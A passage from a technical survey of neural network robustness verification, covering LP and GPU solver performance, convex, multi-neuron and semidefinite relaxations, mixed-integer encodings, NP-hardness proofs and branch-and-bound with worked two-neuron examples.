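| HPR-LP-C, a first-order GPU solver | 49 | 13 |

The averages are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme cases. The GPU solver only had to reach an accuracy of 10^−4, and it takes longer when the tolerance is tighter.

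Whether GPU solvers are faster than Gurobi depends on the program. In *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), five GPU solvers finished one program in 3 to 6 seconds, while Gurobi took 1,862 seconds. On another, Gurobi took 413 seconds, the fastest GPU solver took 12,935, and the other four reached the five-hour time limit. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that moving a first-order method to a GPU made it 5 times faster on small programs and 22 times faster on large ones. None of these benchmarks was built from neural networks, so they are only a rough guide to verification.

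Zhou and colleagues timed solvers on linear programs used to tighten neuron bounds when verifying ACAS Xu, a set of small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Gurobi took 2.50 seconds to solve the programs fully and 2.08 seconds when limited to a single simplex step, so most of the time was spent on setup. A specialised GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds, with an average error of 0.00085.

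The ratio is more reliable than the absolute times. The results table lists the times per call, averaged over 30 million calls, but 30 million calls of 2.5 seconds would take more than two years in sequence. The main text gives the same times per round, which makes more sense if each round includes many programs. The programs were tiny because their variables were only the network's inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about a program that includes every hidden neuron.

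Zhou and colleagues also tried PDLP, a first-order solver from Google. Limited to ten steps, it failed to return a valid bound 48% of the time. An unfinished search for a maximum may stop below it, and a verifier that used that value as an upper bound could certify a false property. Every linear program that maximises has a dual, a minimisation problem whose feasible solutions all give valid upper bounds on the maximum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) recommends solving the dual when the envelopes are curved, partly because the solver can stop at any time and still have a sound bound.

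Many modern verifiers don't use LP solvers. Kern and colleagues note that if each neuron has exactly one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, bound propagation gives the same answer as a solver under mild conditions and takes far less time. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used bound propagation on a single GPU and reported a tenfold speedup over LP-based methods.

### Why the hidden variables stay in the program

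A robustness query concerns only inputs and outputs, so the variables for the hidden neurons can be eliminated, but doing so can greatly increase the number of inequalities. The standard procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds, so p lower bounds and q upper bounds become p·q inequalities. Many of these may be redundant, but sometimes a very large number are necessary.

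In the two-neuron network, the output y = z1 + z2 has four inequalities that bound it from below: z1 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ x1 + x2, z2 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ x1 − x2. Eliminating z1 and z2 leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x1 + x2, y ≥ x1 − x2, y ≥ 2·x1.

These are the formulas of the network's four linear regions. For n neurons whose pre-activations vary independently, the linear program needs 2n inequalities with the hidden variables and 2^n, one per region, without them. For twenty neurons, that is 40 inequalities instead of 1,048,576.

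Elsewhere in optimisation, some polytopes also have a much shorter description in a higher-dimensional space, called an extended formulation. Hertrich and Loho (2024) study these in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*. One of their examples is the polytope that describes all the ways to connect the n points of a graph without a loop. It needs exponentially many inequalities in its own space, but with added variables, a number proportional to n³ is enough. They also prove that if a network has s neurons that each take the maximum of k linear functions, and only the weights attached to the inputs may be negative, then k·s inequalities exactly describe all the points on or above the graph of the network's function.

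Khalfin's slides include a rule that tries to avoid extra variables in the linear part of a layer. If the layer's inputs satisfy A·x ≤ c and its output is z = W·x + b, the rule describes the outputs by

A·W^(−1)·(z − b) ≤ c.

This method substitutes x = W^(−1)·(z − b) into the original inequalities, so it works only if W is invertible, a condition the slides omit. When W is invertible, the result is exact and has as many inequalities as before. But W must be square to be invertible, and most layers change the number of units. In the 49-3-3-10 network, only the step from three neurons to three could have an invertible W.

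The first layer of that network maps 49 inputs x to three pre-activations z, so many values of x give the same z and no formula can recover x from z. Eliminating x leaves a polytope of possible pre-activations with up to 49 × 48 = 2,352 faces, since each pair of inputs can produce two parallel faces. With ten neurons in the layer, the maximum would be about 4.1 billion. Keeping x in the program and writing z = W·x + b as three equations is much easier and works for any W.

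### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, process a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers allow the output at one position to depend on other positions. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, sets out the calculation. Each token i has a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all computed linearly from the token's vector. A unit called an attention head then computes

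s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d_k, α_ij = e^(s_ij)/Σ_l e^(s_il), and the output Σ_j α_ij·v_j,

where d_k is the length of each query. The middle step, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

If the tokens can vary, both q_i and k_j are variables, and a linear program cannot multiply two variables. It has to replace each product p = x·y with linear inequalities. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)·(y − l_y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

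p ≥ l_x·y + l_y·x − l_x·l_y.

Using the upper limits in the same way gives three more inequalities, so each product adds four. Keeping only one lower and one upper bound per product would reduce this to two. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) also bounds the products and divisions in attention with linear functions.

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, and its queries, keys and values have 64 coordinates. Each position attends to itself and all earlier positions, so n tokens form n(n + 1)/2 pairs. In each head, a pair requires 64 products to compute its score and another 64 to multiply the value by the attention weight. The table compares the number of these products with the number of GELU neurons, which is 3,072 per token in each block.

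| Tokens | Products in attention | Inequalities for the products | GELU neurons | GELU envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 million | 10 million | 0.6 million | 1.2 million |
| 128 | 152 million | 609 million | 4.7 million | 9.4 million |
| 1,024 | 9.7 billion | 38.7 billion | 37.7 million | 75.5 million |

The GELU envelopes grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the inequalities for attention grow with its square.

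Softmax adds to the quadratic part. The program can bound each exponential below by a tangent and above by the line joining its endpoints. It must also bound one reciprocal per query and multiply it by each of that query's exponentials, so each attention weight adds at least six inequalities, or about 450 million in total for 1,024 tokens. Bounding the exponentials also requires intermediate bounds on the scores, and finding these by linear programming would take two programs for each of the 75.6 million scores.

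Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's 768 coordinates and divides by a measure of their spread. The subtraction is linear, but the rest requires 768 squares, a reciprocal square root and 768 products. GPT-2 small does this 25 times per token, so the number of these operations is large but grows only in proportion to sequence length.

These totals assume that every token can vary. If only the last token can vary, all earlier positions stay constant throughout the network. The last token's query is then multiplied by fixed keys from those positions, which a linear program can handle exactly. Only the last token's own key and value create products of two variables, so each head has 128 such products regardless of sequence length. A change to the first token can affect every later position, so the full count applies.

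Researchers disagree about which operation makes attention hard to verify. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty to softmax, but Ataei attributes it to the products between queries and keys. He proves that when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. He also shows that the problem for boxes can be solved in polynomial time if the query is fixed.

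The results in *Vertex-Softmax* seem to support Ataei's explanation. The method finds the exact minimum of a linear function of the softmax outputs when each score has its own interval. In small experiments, it took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.8 to 19.2 seconds for a linear relaxation. Softmax is easy to handle once the intervals are known, but treating the scores as independent ignores that they all depend on the same query.

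## How loose the relaxation is, and what tighter constraints cost

The relaxation gap is the difference between the linear program's bound and the true maximum. If the gap puts the bound above the threshold, the verifier cannot prove the property even if it is true. A faster solver doesn't help, because the program's optimum is itself too high. Only more constraints can lower it, and all known ways of adding them take more computation.

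### The gap in the two-neuron network

Take the full square, where x1 and x2 each run from −1 to 1 and the largest output is 2. Both pre-activations run from −2 to 2, so the upper sides of the triangles are

z1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and z2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2.

Adding the upper bounds on z1 and z2 gives z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 2, which reaches 3 when x1 = 1. For example, at the input (1, 0), the triangles allow z1 = z2 = 1.5, while the network computes 1 for both. The true maximum of the sum is 2, so the relaxation gap is 1.

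Each triangle is the smallest possible convex relaxation of its neuron, so the error comes from treating the neurons separately, as it did with the interval bounds on the smaller box. Here z1 and z2 peak at different corners of the square. The inequality z1 + z2 ≤ 2 holds throughout the square, and adding it to the program removes the error. But we knew the constant only because we had already solved the problem. In general, finding the constant for a joint inequality is itself a small verification problem.

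The gap makes networks look less robust than they are. If each input can change by up to r from the origin, the output is at most 2r, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3r. With a threshold of 1, the classification is robust up to r = 0.5, but the linear program can prove this only up to r = 0.33.

### How gaps grow over layers

Gaps in early layers widen the gaps in later layers. Suppose a block takes two numbers p and q and returns ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q) − 1. If p and q lie between −1 and 1, so does the result. We can therefore stack these blocks in a tree, where each block takes the results of two separate blocks below it, and the true maximum stays at 1 at any depth.

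The relaxation gives a much looser bound. If it allows p and q to reach u, the worst case is p = q = u, where the first neuron outputs 2u. The second neuron's pre-activation is 0 there, but its triangle allows an output of (u + 1)/2 because its pre-activation range is −(u + 1) to u + 1. The upper bound on the result is 2.5u − 0.5. Starting from u = 1, the bounds after one, two, three and four layers are 2, 4.5, 10.75 and about 26.4. Adding the joint inequality to every block would keep the bound at 1.

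This network is built to show the effect. The mechanism is general, but the growth in a trained network depends on its weights. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness: the intermediate bounds don't account for how neurons in a layer depend on each other, every unstable neuron adds some error, and loose bounds in one layer widen the triangles in the next. They warn that the third may be a particular problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

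### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that no method that limits a neuron's output using only that neuron's own pre-activation can give a better bound than the program that uses the tightest convex limits. For ReLU, this is the triangle program. They also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, without relaxing the neurons first, gives exactly the same optimum as this program. The result also covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over windows that don't overlap.

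The theorem does not show whether the best triangle program is good enough in practice. To find out, the researchers solved a linear program for every intermediate bound and then solved the final programs exactly. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The networks were trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and included fully connected networks with 200 or 500 hidden neurons and several convolutional networks.

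The table shows the share of MNIST test images that each method could not certify, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had a limit of one hour per query. Where it ran out of time, the table gives a range that contains the true share.

| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Exact solver | Best triangle program | Fast approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
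| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against the relaxation itself | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, at least 12.9% of the test images are robust, but no method subject to the barrier can verify them. The extra computation raised the verified share by only 8.7 percentage points over the fast bound.

A second experiment used ten images from each dataset to measure how far each pixel could change before the guarantee failed. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, an attack succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance. For CIFAR-10, it succeeded at 1.5 to 2 times that distance. The attack can miss nearby counterexamples, which may explain part of the gap, so the comparison with exact answers is stronger evidence.

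The third row is an exception because its network was trained with Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method, which rewards good bounds under the relaxation. The triangle program comes within three points of the exact answer for this network. However, the network misclassified 4.1% of unmodified test images, about twice as many as the ordinary one. Someone who can choose how to train a network may accept that error rate, but the method doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network.

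### One neuron and all its inputs

The barrier applies only to methods that look at a neuron through its pre-activation. Anderson and colleagues (2020) described the smallest convex set that contains a neuron's output together with all of its separate inputs. In the two-neuron network, this replaces the upper side of each triangle with two inequalities:

z1 ≤ x1 + 1 and z1 ≤ x2 + 1,
z2 ≤ x1 + 1 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2.

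Adding z1 ≤ x2 + 1 to z2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2. This closes the gap even though no constraint involves both neurons.

The drawback is the number of inequalities. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, where n is even. Its exact description has one inequality for every way of choosing half of the inputs: z is at most the sum of (x_i + 1) over the chosen half. The upper side of the triangle is the average of these inequalities. There are 252 inequalities for 10 inputs, 184,756 for 20 inputs and about 3 × 10^234 for a 784-pixel image.

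A verifier doesn't have to write down all of these inequalities. It can solve the triangle program first, look for an inequality that the solution violates, add it and solve again. For this neuron, the most violated inequality is the one that uses the n/2 smallest inputs, so sorting the inputs finds it. Anderson and colleagues showed that a similarly quick search works for any weights. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* added inequalities of this kind to bound propagation, and its fast algorithm verified more than the best possible method subject to the barrier. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* then developed specialised solvers that keep only a small fraction of the exponentially many inequalities in memory.

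Even this description can leave a gap. If the two-neuron network instead outputs z1 + z2 − x1, its output equals the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is at most 1. At the origin, the new inequalities still allow z1 = z2 = 1, which gives a bound of 2, the same as for the triangles. Closing this gap requires an inequality that involves both neurons, z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 1. This inequality is valid because z1 + z2 is a convex function of the input and the inequality holds at all four corners of the square.

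### Constraints on groups of neurons

Multi-neuron relaxations derive such joint inequalities systematically. PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) forms small groups of neurons within a layer and approximates the smallest convex set that contains each group's inputs and outputs. The groups have to stay small because a group of k neurons can have 2^k activation patterns. Even groups of three are numerous, with 161,700 possible in a layer with 100 unstable neurons, so PRIMA keeps the number manageable by limiting how much its groups overlap.

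Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, constrain only two or three neurons at a time in the whole network. After ordinary bound propagation, their method scores the unstable neurons by how much they seem to loosen the output bound, then takes the top neurons from the layer with the highest total score. Verifiers already use scores like these to decide which neuron to split into cases, so choosing the neurons adds little computation.

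For the chosen neurons, the method writes inequalities whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, with at least two of them nonzero. A group of d neurons has 3^d − 2d − 1 such sets of coefficients, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To find the constant in each inequality, the method bounds the weighted sum separately for every on/off combination of the neurons and keeps the loosest bound, so the inequality stays sound. It then solves linear programs with these inequalities to tighten the bounds on the other neurons. In a worked example with two inputs and five hidden neurons, bound propagation put the output between −0.15 and 40.1. Eight joint inequalities on one pair of neurons narrowed this to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proved that the output is positive.

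Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. They compared this version with ordinary Marabou and with a version that generates joint inequalities for nearly every neuron.

| Network | Queries | Ordinary bounds | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
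| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total solved | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Most of the gain came from the 8 × 100 network, where a few good inequalities raised the share of queries solved from a third to nearly all. Constraining nearly every neuron usually used up the time limit, although it solved every query on the network with products and softmax. The networks are small, and the baseline is one verifier running on two-core machines, so the experiment is better evidence that a few joint inequalities can be worth the extra computation than that this verifier would beat others.

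### What convex relaxations can bound exactly

So far we have fixed the network and varied the relaxation. We can also ask whether choosing a different network to compute the same function could make the bounds exact.

The triangle relaxation can sometimes be exact for a function of one input. For example, it gives the exact maximum of a sum of ReLUs with positive weights on any interval. The upper side of each triangle meets its ReLU at both ends of the interval, so the sum of the upper sides is a straight line that equals the function at both ends. The function is convex, so both it and the line reach their maximum at an end, where they are equal. With two inputs, the neurons can reach their extremes at different corners, as z1 and z2 do, so this argument fails.

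Baader and colleagues (2024) proved that redesigning the network cannot always make the triangle relaxation exact. No ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs, even though this function is convex, never decreases and has only two linear pieces.

Multi-neuron relaxations are tighter but still have a limit. Consider one input x between −1 and 1, with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). One of the two is always zero, so a second layer that computes the smaller of them, h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2), always outputs 0. The possible pairs (h1, h2) run from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex set that contains them also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the second layer outputs 0.5. Even the tightest convex relaxation of each layer, applied one layer at a time, therefore gives an upper bound of 0.5.

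Describing both layers together removes this gap, but Mao and colleagues (2026) proved that for any fixed number of layers that a relaxation describes perfectly together, some deeper network still has a gap. They also found two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. One adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network without changing its function, which would not make single-neuron relaxations exact. The other divides the input set into convex pieces, which is the idea behind exact verifiers.

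A verifier only needs a bound on the right side of a threshold, not an exact bound, so these theorems matter less for verification than they may seem to. The positive result also has a drawback, because optimising over a perfect description of even one wide layer is as hard as exactly verifying a network with one hidden layer.

### Semidefinite relaxations

The main alternative to adding linear inequalities is a semidefinite program, which can handle products of variables. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that z = max(0, a) is equivalent to three conditions:

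z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z·(z − a) = 0.

The last condition forces z to be either 0 or a. To include it, the semidefinite program gives every product of two quantities its own variable. A matrix P contains these variables, the quantities themselves and the number 1. The condition is then a linear equation in the entries of P.

Requiring each entry of P to equal the actual product would make the problem as hard as before, so the program requires only that P is positive semidefinite, which means that v·(Pv) is at least zero for every vector v. The program is a relaxation because every matrix of true products meets this condition, but so do some other matrices.

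For the two-neuron network, we calculate that its bound on z1 + z2 is 1 + √2. In the worst case, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but the separate variable for x2² equals 1, which allows z1 = z2 = (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. The table compares this bound with those from the other relaxations on the full square.

| Relaxation | Bound on z1 + z2 | Bound on z1 + z2 − x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 3 | 2 |
| Each neuron with all its inputs | 2 | 2 |
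| Triangles and z1 + z2 ≤ x1 + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| True maximum | 2 | 1 |

The semidefinite program gives tighter bounds than the triangles on both outputs, without requiring a choice of joint inequality. Its advantage grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues studied a layer of m neurons with d inputs between −1 and 1, random weights of −1 or 1, and an output equal to the sum of the neurons. When every input is 0, every neuron outputs 0, but each triangle allows d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least m·d/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). If m and d are equal, the linear program then overestimates the maximum by a factor that grows at least as fast as √d.

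The experiments used 1,000 MNIST test images and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained for a different kind of certificate, the linear program failed to certify 97% of the images and the semidefinite program failed on 20%. An attack succeeded on 15%, so a tighter relaxation could have certified at most another 5% of the images. On a similar network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the linear program failed on 22% and the semidefinite program on 20%. On a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the linear program failed on 100% and the semidefinite program on 18%, but both used interval arithmetic for the intermediate bounds, and tighter bounds would have improved the linear program's result.

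The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program, because of the size of its matrix. For the network with 350 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, the matrix has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. Doubling the number of rows quadruples the number of entries. For VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons, the matrix would have about 1.8 × 10^14 entries.

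Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tighten the relaxation further and try to avoid storing the large matrix. They write each pre-activation as the difference between two nonnegative numbers, its positive and negative parts, at least one of which is zero. The product of any two parts is therefore also nonnegative, and they add this constraint for every entry of the matrix. They then replace the n × n matrix with the product of an n × 2 matrix and its transpose, which reduces the number of variables from about n² to 2n.

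The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum, and the value there may not be a valid bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for a certificate that the optimum is global. On random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the method matched the exact answer in 95% of queries and never certified a false optimum. However, finding the certificate currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the one the method was designed to avoid. Solving the tighter relaxation directly ran out of memory on a network with just 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays this accurate on larger, trained networks.

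The approach that has scaled furthest puts semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes measured by Euclidean distance, so the input set is a ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the values at each layer in a box, and in 784 dimensions the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, used ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes. But a layer's weights usually tilt an ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be much too wide in some directions.

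The new method keeps the tilted shape by passing the previous layer's set through the weights exactly. This would normally require a large matrix to be positive semidefinite at every step. The method instead uses a simpler sufficient test, which compares each diagonal entry with a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row and runs quickly on a GPU. Because the test is stricter than necessary, the bound may be looser, but it remains sound.

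The table shows the share of test images that each of three methods verified without splitting into cases. α-CROWN is a bound-propagation method that adjusts the slopes of its lower lines to improve the bound. The last column shows the share of images on which an attack failed, and no verifier can exceed this share.

| Network | ReLU neurons | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
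| MNIST, ordinary training | 4,804 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 6,244 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to change slowly | 62,464 | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |

The new method took 8 to 25 seconds per image on these networks. Chiu and colleagues describe full semidefinite programs as prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons, so verifying a network six times that size is a clear advance. But that network was trained to limit how quickly its output can change with its input, and SDP-CROWN already did almost as well on it. The networks trained without this limit had at most 6,244 neurons. All the tests used Euclidean distance, which favours methods built around ellipsoids, so they don't show how much the method would gain on the box-shaped input sets that most robustness queries use.

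## Exact verification by integer programming and branching

When a relaxation leaves a query undecided, a verifier can reach an exact answer by treating the on and off cases of some neurons separately. Fixing a neuron as on or off replaces its triangle with a single line segment, which usually tightens the bound. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier fixes.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

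*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied mixed-integer programs, in which only some variables must be whole numbers, to robustness queries. The encoding gives each unstable neuron, with bounds l < 0 < u, a binary variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·δ, z ≤ a − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ a, which together with z ≥ a gives z = a. If δ = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ a then forces the pre-activation a to be at most zero. Stable neurons need no binary variable.

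If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the third inequality requires δ to be at least z/u, and substituting δ = z/u into the fourth gives z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). This is the upper side of the triangle, so dropping the whole-number requirement turns the mixed-integer program back into the triangle program. Solvers start from this relaxation and have less work when l and u are tight.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a version without tight bounds when they compared their verifier with general-purpose solvers. They replaced −l and u with a very large constant M, which makes the upper side z ≤ (a + M)/2. If M is 1,000, the relaxation allows a neuron with a pre-activation of 0 to output 500. With the correct bounds of −2 and 2, it allows at most 1. This may be part of why they found that such solvers could handle only very small networks. Tight bounds are not always available,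 however. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that suitable bounds are sure to exist for every neuron only if the query bounds every input.

Fixing the value of every binary variable leaves an ordinary LP, and with k unstable neurons there are 2^k ways to fix them. At a thousand LPs per second, trying them all would take 12 days for 30 unstable neurons and about 37 million years for 60. Many of the choices may be impossible, as they were for ten neurons with two inputs, but a solver has to find out which ones.

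### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

A cleverer method might avoid this growth for some networks, but probably not for all. Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, and that a fast method for finding counterexamples would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

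The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Take

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

We write true as 1 and false as 0, so "not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause is true if its three terms add up to at least 1, and one ReLU neuron can test this. For the two clauses, the network computes

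y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) and y2 = 1 − ReLU(p + q − r − 1).

Each result is 1 if its clause is true and 0 if false. Setting p = 1 and q = r = 0 gives y1 + y2 = 2, so both clauses are true. Setting p = q = 1 and r = 0 gives y1 + y2 = 1, because the second clause is false. A verifier that checks whether y1 + y2 always stays below 2 is therefore checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

The remaining difficulty is that network inputs can be fractions. If every variable is 0.5, the terms of any clause add to 1.5, so every formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by computing ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at p = 0.5 both neurons output 0, so the sum is 0 and the fraction is still allowed. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in this part of the proof and repaired it. One repair is to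 require the sum to equal ε exactly, which happens only at p = 0 and p = 1. The construction then needs one ReLU neuron per clause and two per variable, or eight for this formula.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the argument that a counterexample has a short proof. The original argument used the counterexample itself as the proof, but didn't limit the number of digits in its coordinates. They use the activation pattern instead, which a computer can check by solving one LP. If the LP has a solution, it has one whose coordinates are short enough. Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons, since with a fixed limit on that number the problem takes polynomial time, however many inputs there are.

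Sälzer and Lange prove that the hardness persists even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

In practice, NP-completeness makes it easier to certify that a property is false than that it is true. A tool that finds a counterexample can report a single input that anyone can check, but there is no known way to give an equally short proof for each true property. Such a proof may have to list a great many cases.

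### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT construction uses one input per variable, so large formulas need networks with many inputs. This left open whether verification becomes easy when the number of inputs d is small, as in a controller with only a few sensors. If d is fixed, enumerating the linear regions and solving an LP for each takes polynomial time. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, the time is about n^(L·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. A much better algorithm would confine d to a separate factor, so that adding inputs would not raise the power of n.

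Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that such an algorithm almost certainly does not exist, even for one hidden layer. They proved that deciding whether such a network ever gives a positive output is W[1]-hard in d, and researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm of this kind. They also proved that no algorithm can solve every case in a running time whose exponent on the network's size grows more slowly than d, even if the running time has a separate factor that depends on d in any way. This bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The results hold even if every bias is zero, and similar ones cover approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor.

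Their proof encodes a graph problem as a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether we can pick one node of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen nodes. The network has only k inputs, one for the choice of node in each colour, and three neurons for every node and every edge. Its largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a choice exists, and at least 1 lower if not. For five colours, a verifier that could quickly tell whether the largest output is 15 or at most 14 would quickly solve the graph problem.

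So enumerating regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case, although Froese and colleagues note that a better algorithm might still reduce the constant in the exponent. With n = 1,000 neurons and d = 5 inputs, going from n^d to n^(d/2) would reduce the number of steps from 10^15 to about 30 million.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, which the proofs construct by encoding a puzzle or a graph in the weights. They don't establish how often training produces comparably hard networks. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLU neurons each, and so up to 2^300 activation patterns, about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex nevertheless proved several properties of them, because it could ignore or discard many of the neurons during the search. Success on one family of networks doesn't show that trained networks are easy to verify in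 general, so experiments are needed to find out how hard they usually are.

### Branching in the two-neuron network

Branch and bound is the usual way to avoid examining every case. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole query. If that bound is too loose to decide the query, the verifier splits the query in two, for example by fixing one neuron as on in one branch and off in the other, and bounds each branch separately. It splits a branch again only if that branch's bound is still too loose.

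On the full square, the triangle program gives an upper bound of 3 for z1 + z2, but the true maximum is 2. Splitting on z1 and then on z2 has the following effect.

| Case | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | 3 | Split on z1 |
| z1 off | 2 | None |
| z1 on | 3 | Split on z2 |
| z1 on, z2 on | 2 | None |
| z1 on, z2 off | 2 | None |

When z1 is off, only z2 contributes. Its triangle allows at most 2, at the input (1, −1), and the network outputs 2 there, so this branch needs no further splitting. When z1 is on, the bound stays at 3, because at the input (1, 1), z1 is 2 and the triangle still allows z2 to be 1, although its true value is 0. Fixing z2 as on or off removes this error, and the resulting three cases cover the whole square.

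The search solved five LPs, one more than solving each of the four regions directly, so branching saves no work in a network this small. It can save work in larger networks. If a branch still contains 40 unstable neurons, a sufficiently low bound rules out up to 2^40 patterns at once. The number of splits also depends on the threshold. The first bound is enough to prove that z1 + z2 is below 3.5, but proving that it is below 2.5 requires searching the whole tree.

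A verifier can also split the inputs. On the right half of the square, where x1 runs from 0 to 1, the bound falls to about 2.67, and on the strip where x1 is at least 0.9 it falls to about 2.10. Smaller boxes bring the bound as close to 2 as we like but never exactly to 2, whereas two neuron splits reach 2 exactly. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. With 784 inputs, halving the range of each one once would produce 2^784 boxes.

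Reluplex delays splitting ReLU neurons into their two cases. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs these violations one by one using simplex steps, and splits a neuron only after repairing it more than a set number of times.

### Bound propagation

A search tree can have so many branches that solving an LP for each one is often too slow. Bound propagation replaces the solver with a fixed sequence of substitutions. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) work backwards from the output to the inputs.

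To find an upper bound on z1 − z2 over the full square, we replace each neuron with a straight line. The weight on z1 is positive, so we need an upper line for it and use the top of its triangle, (x1 + x2 + 2)/2. The weight on z2 is negative, so we need a lower line. Any line α·(x1 − x2) with α between 0 and 1 will do, because it never rises above ReLU. Substituting both lines gives

z1 − z2 ≤ (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1.

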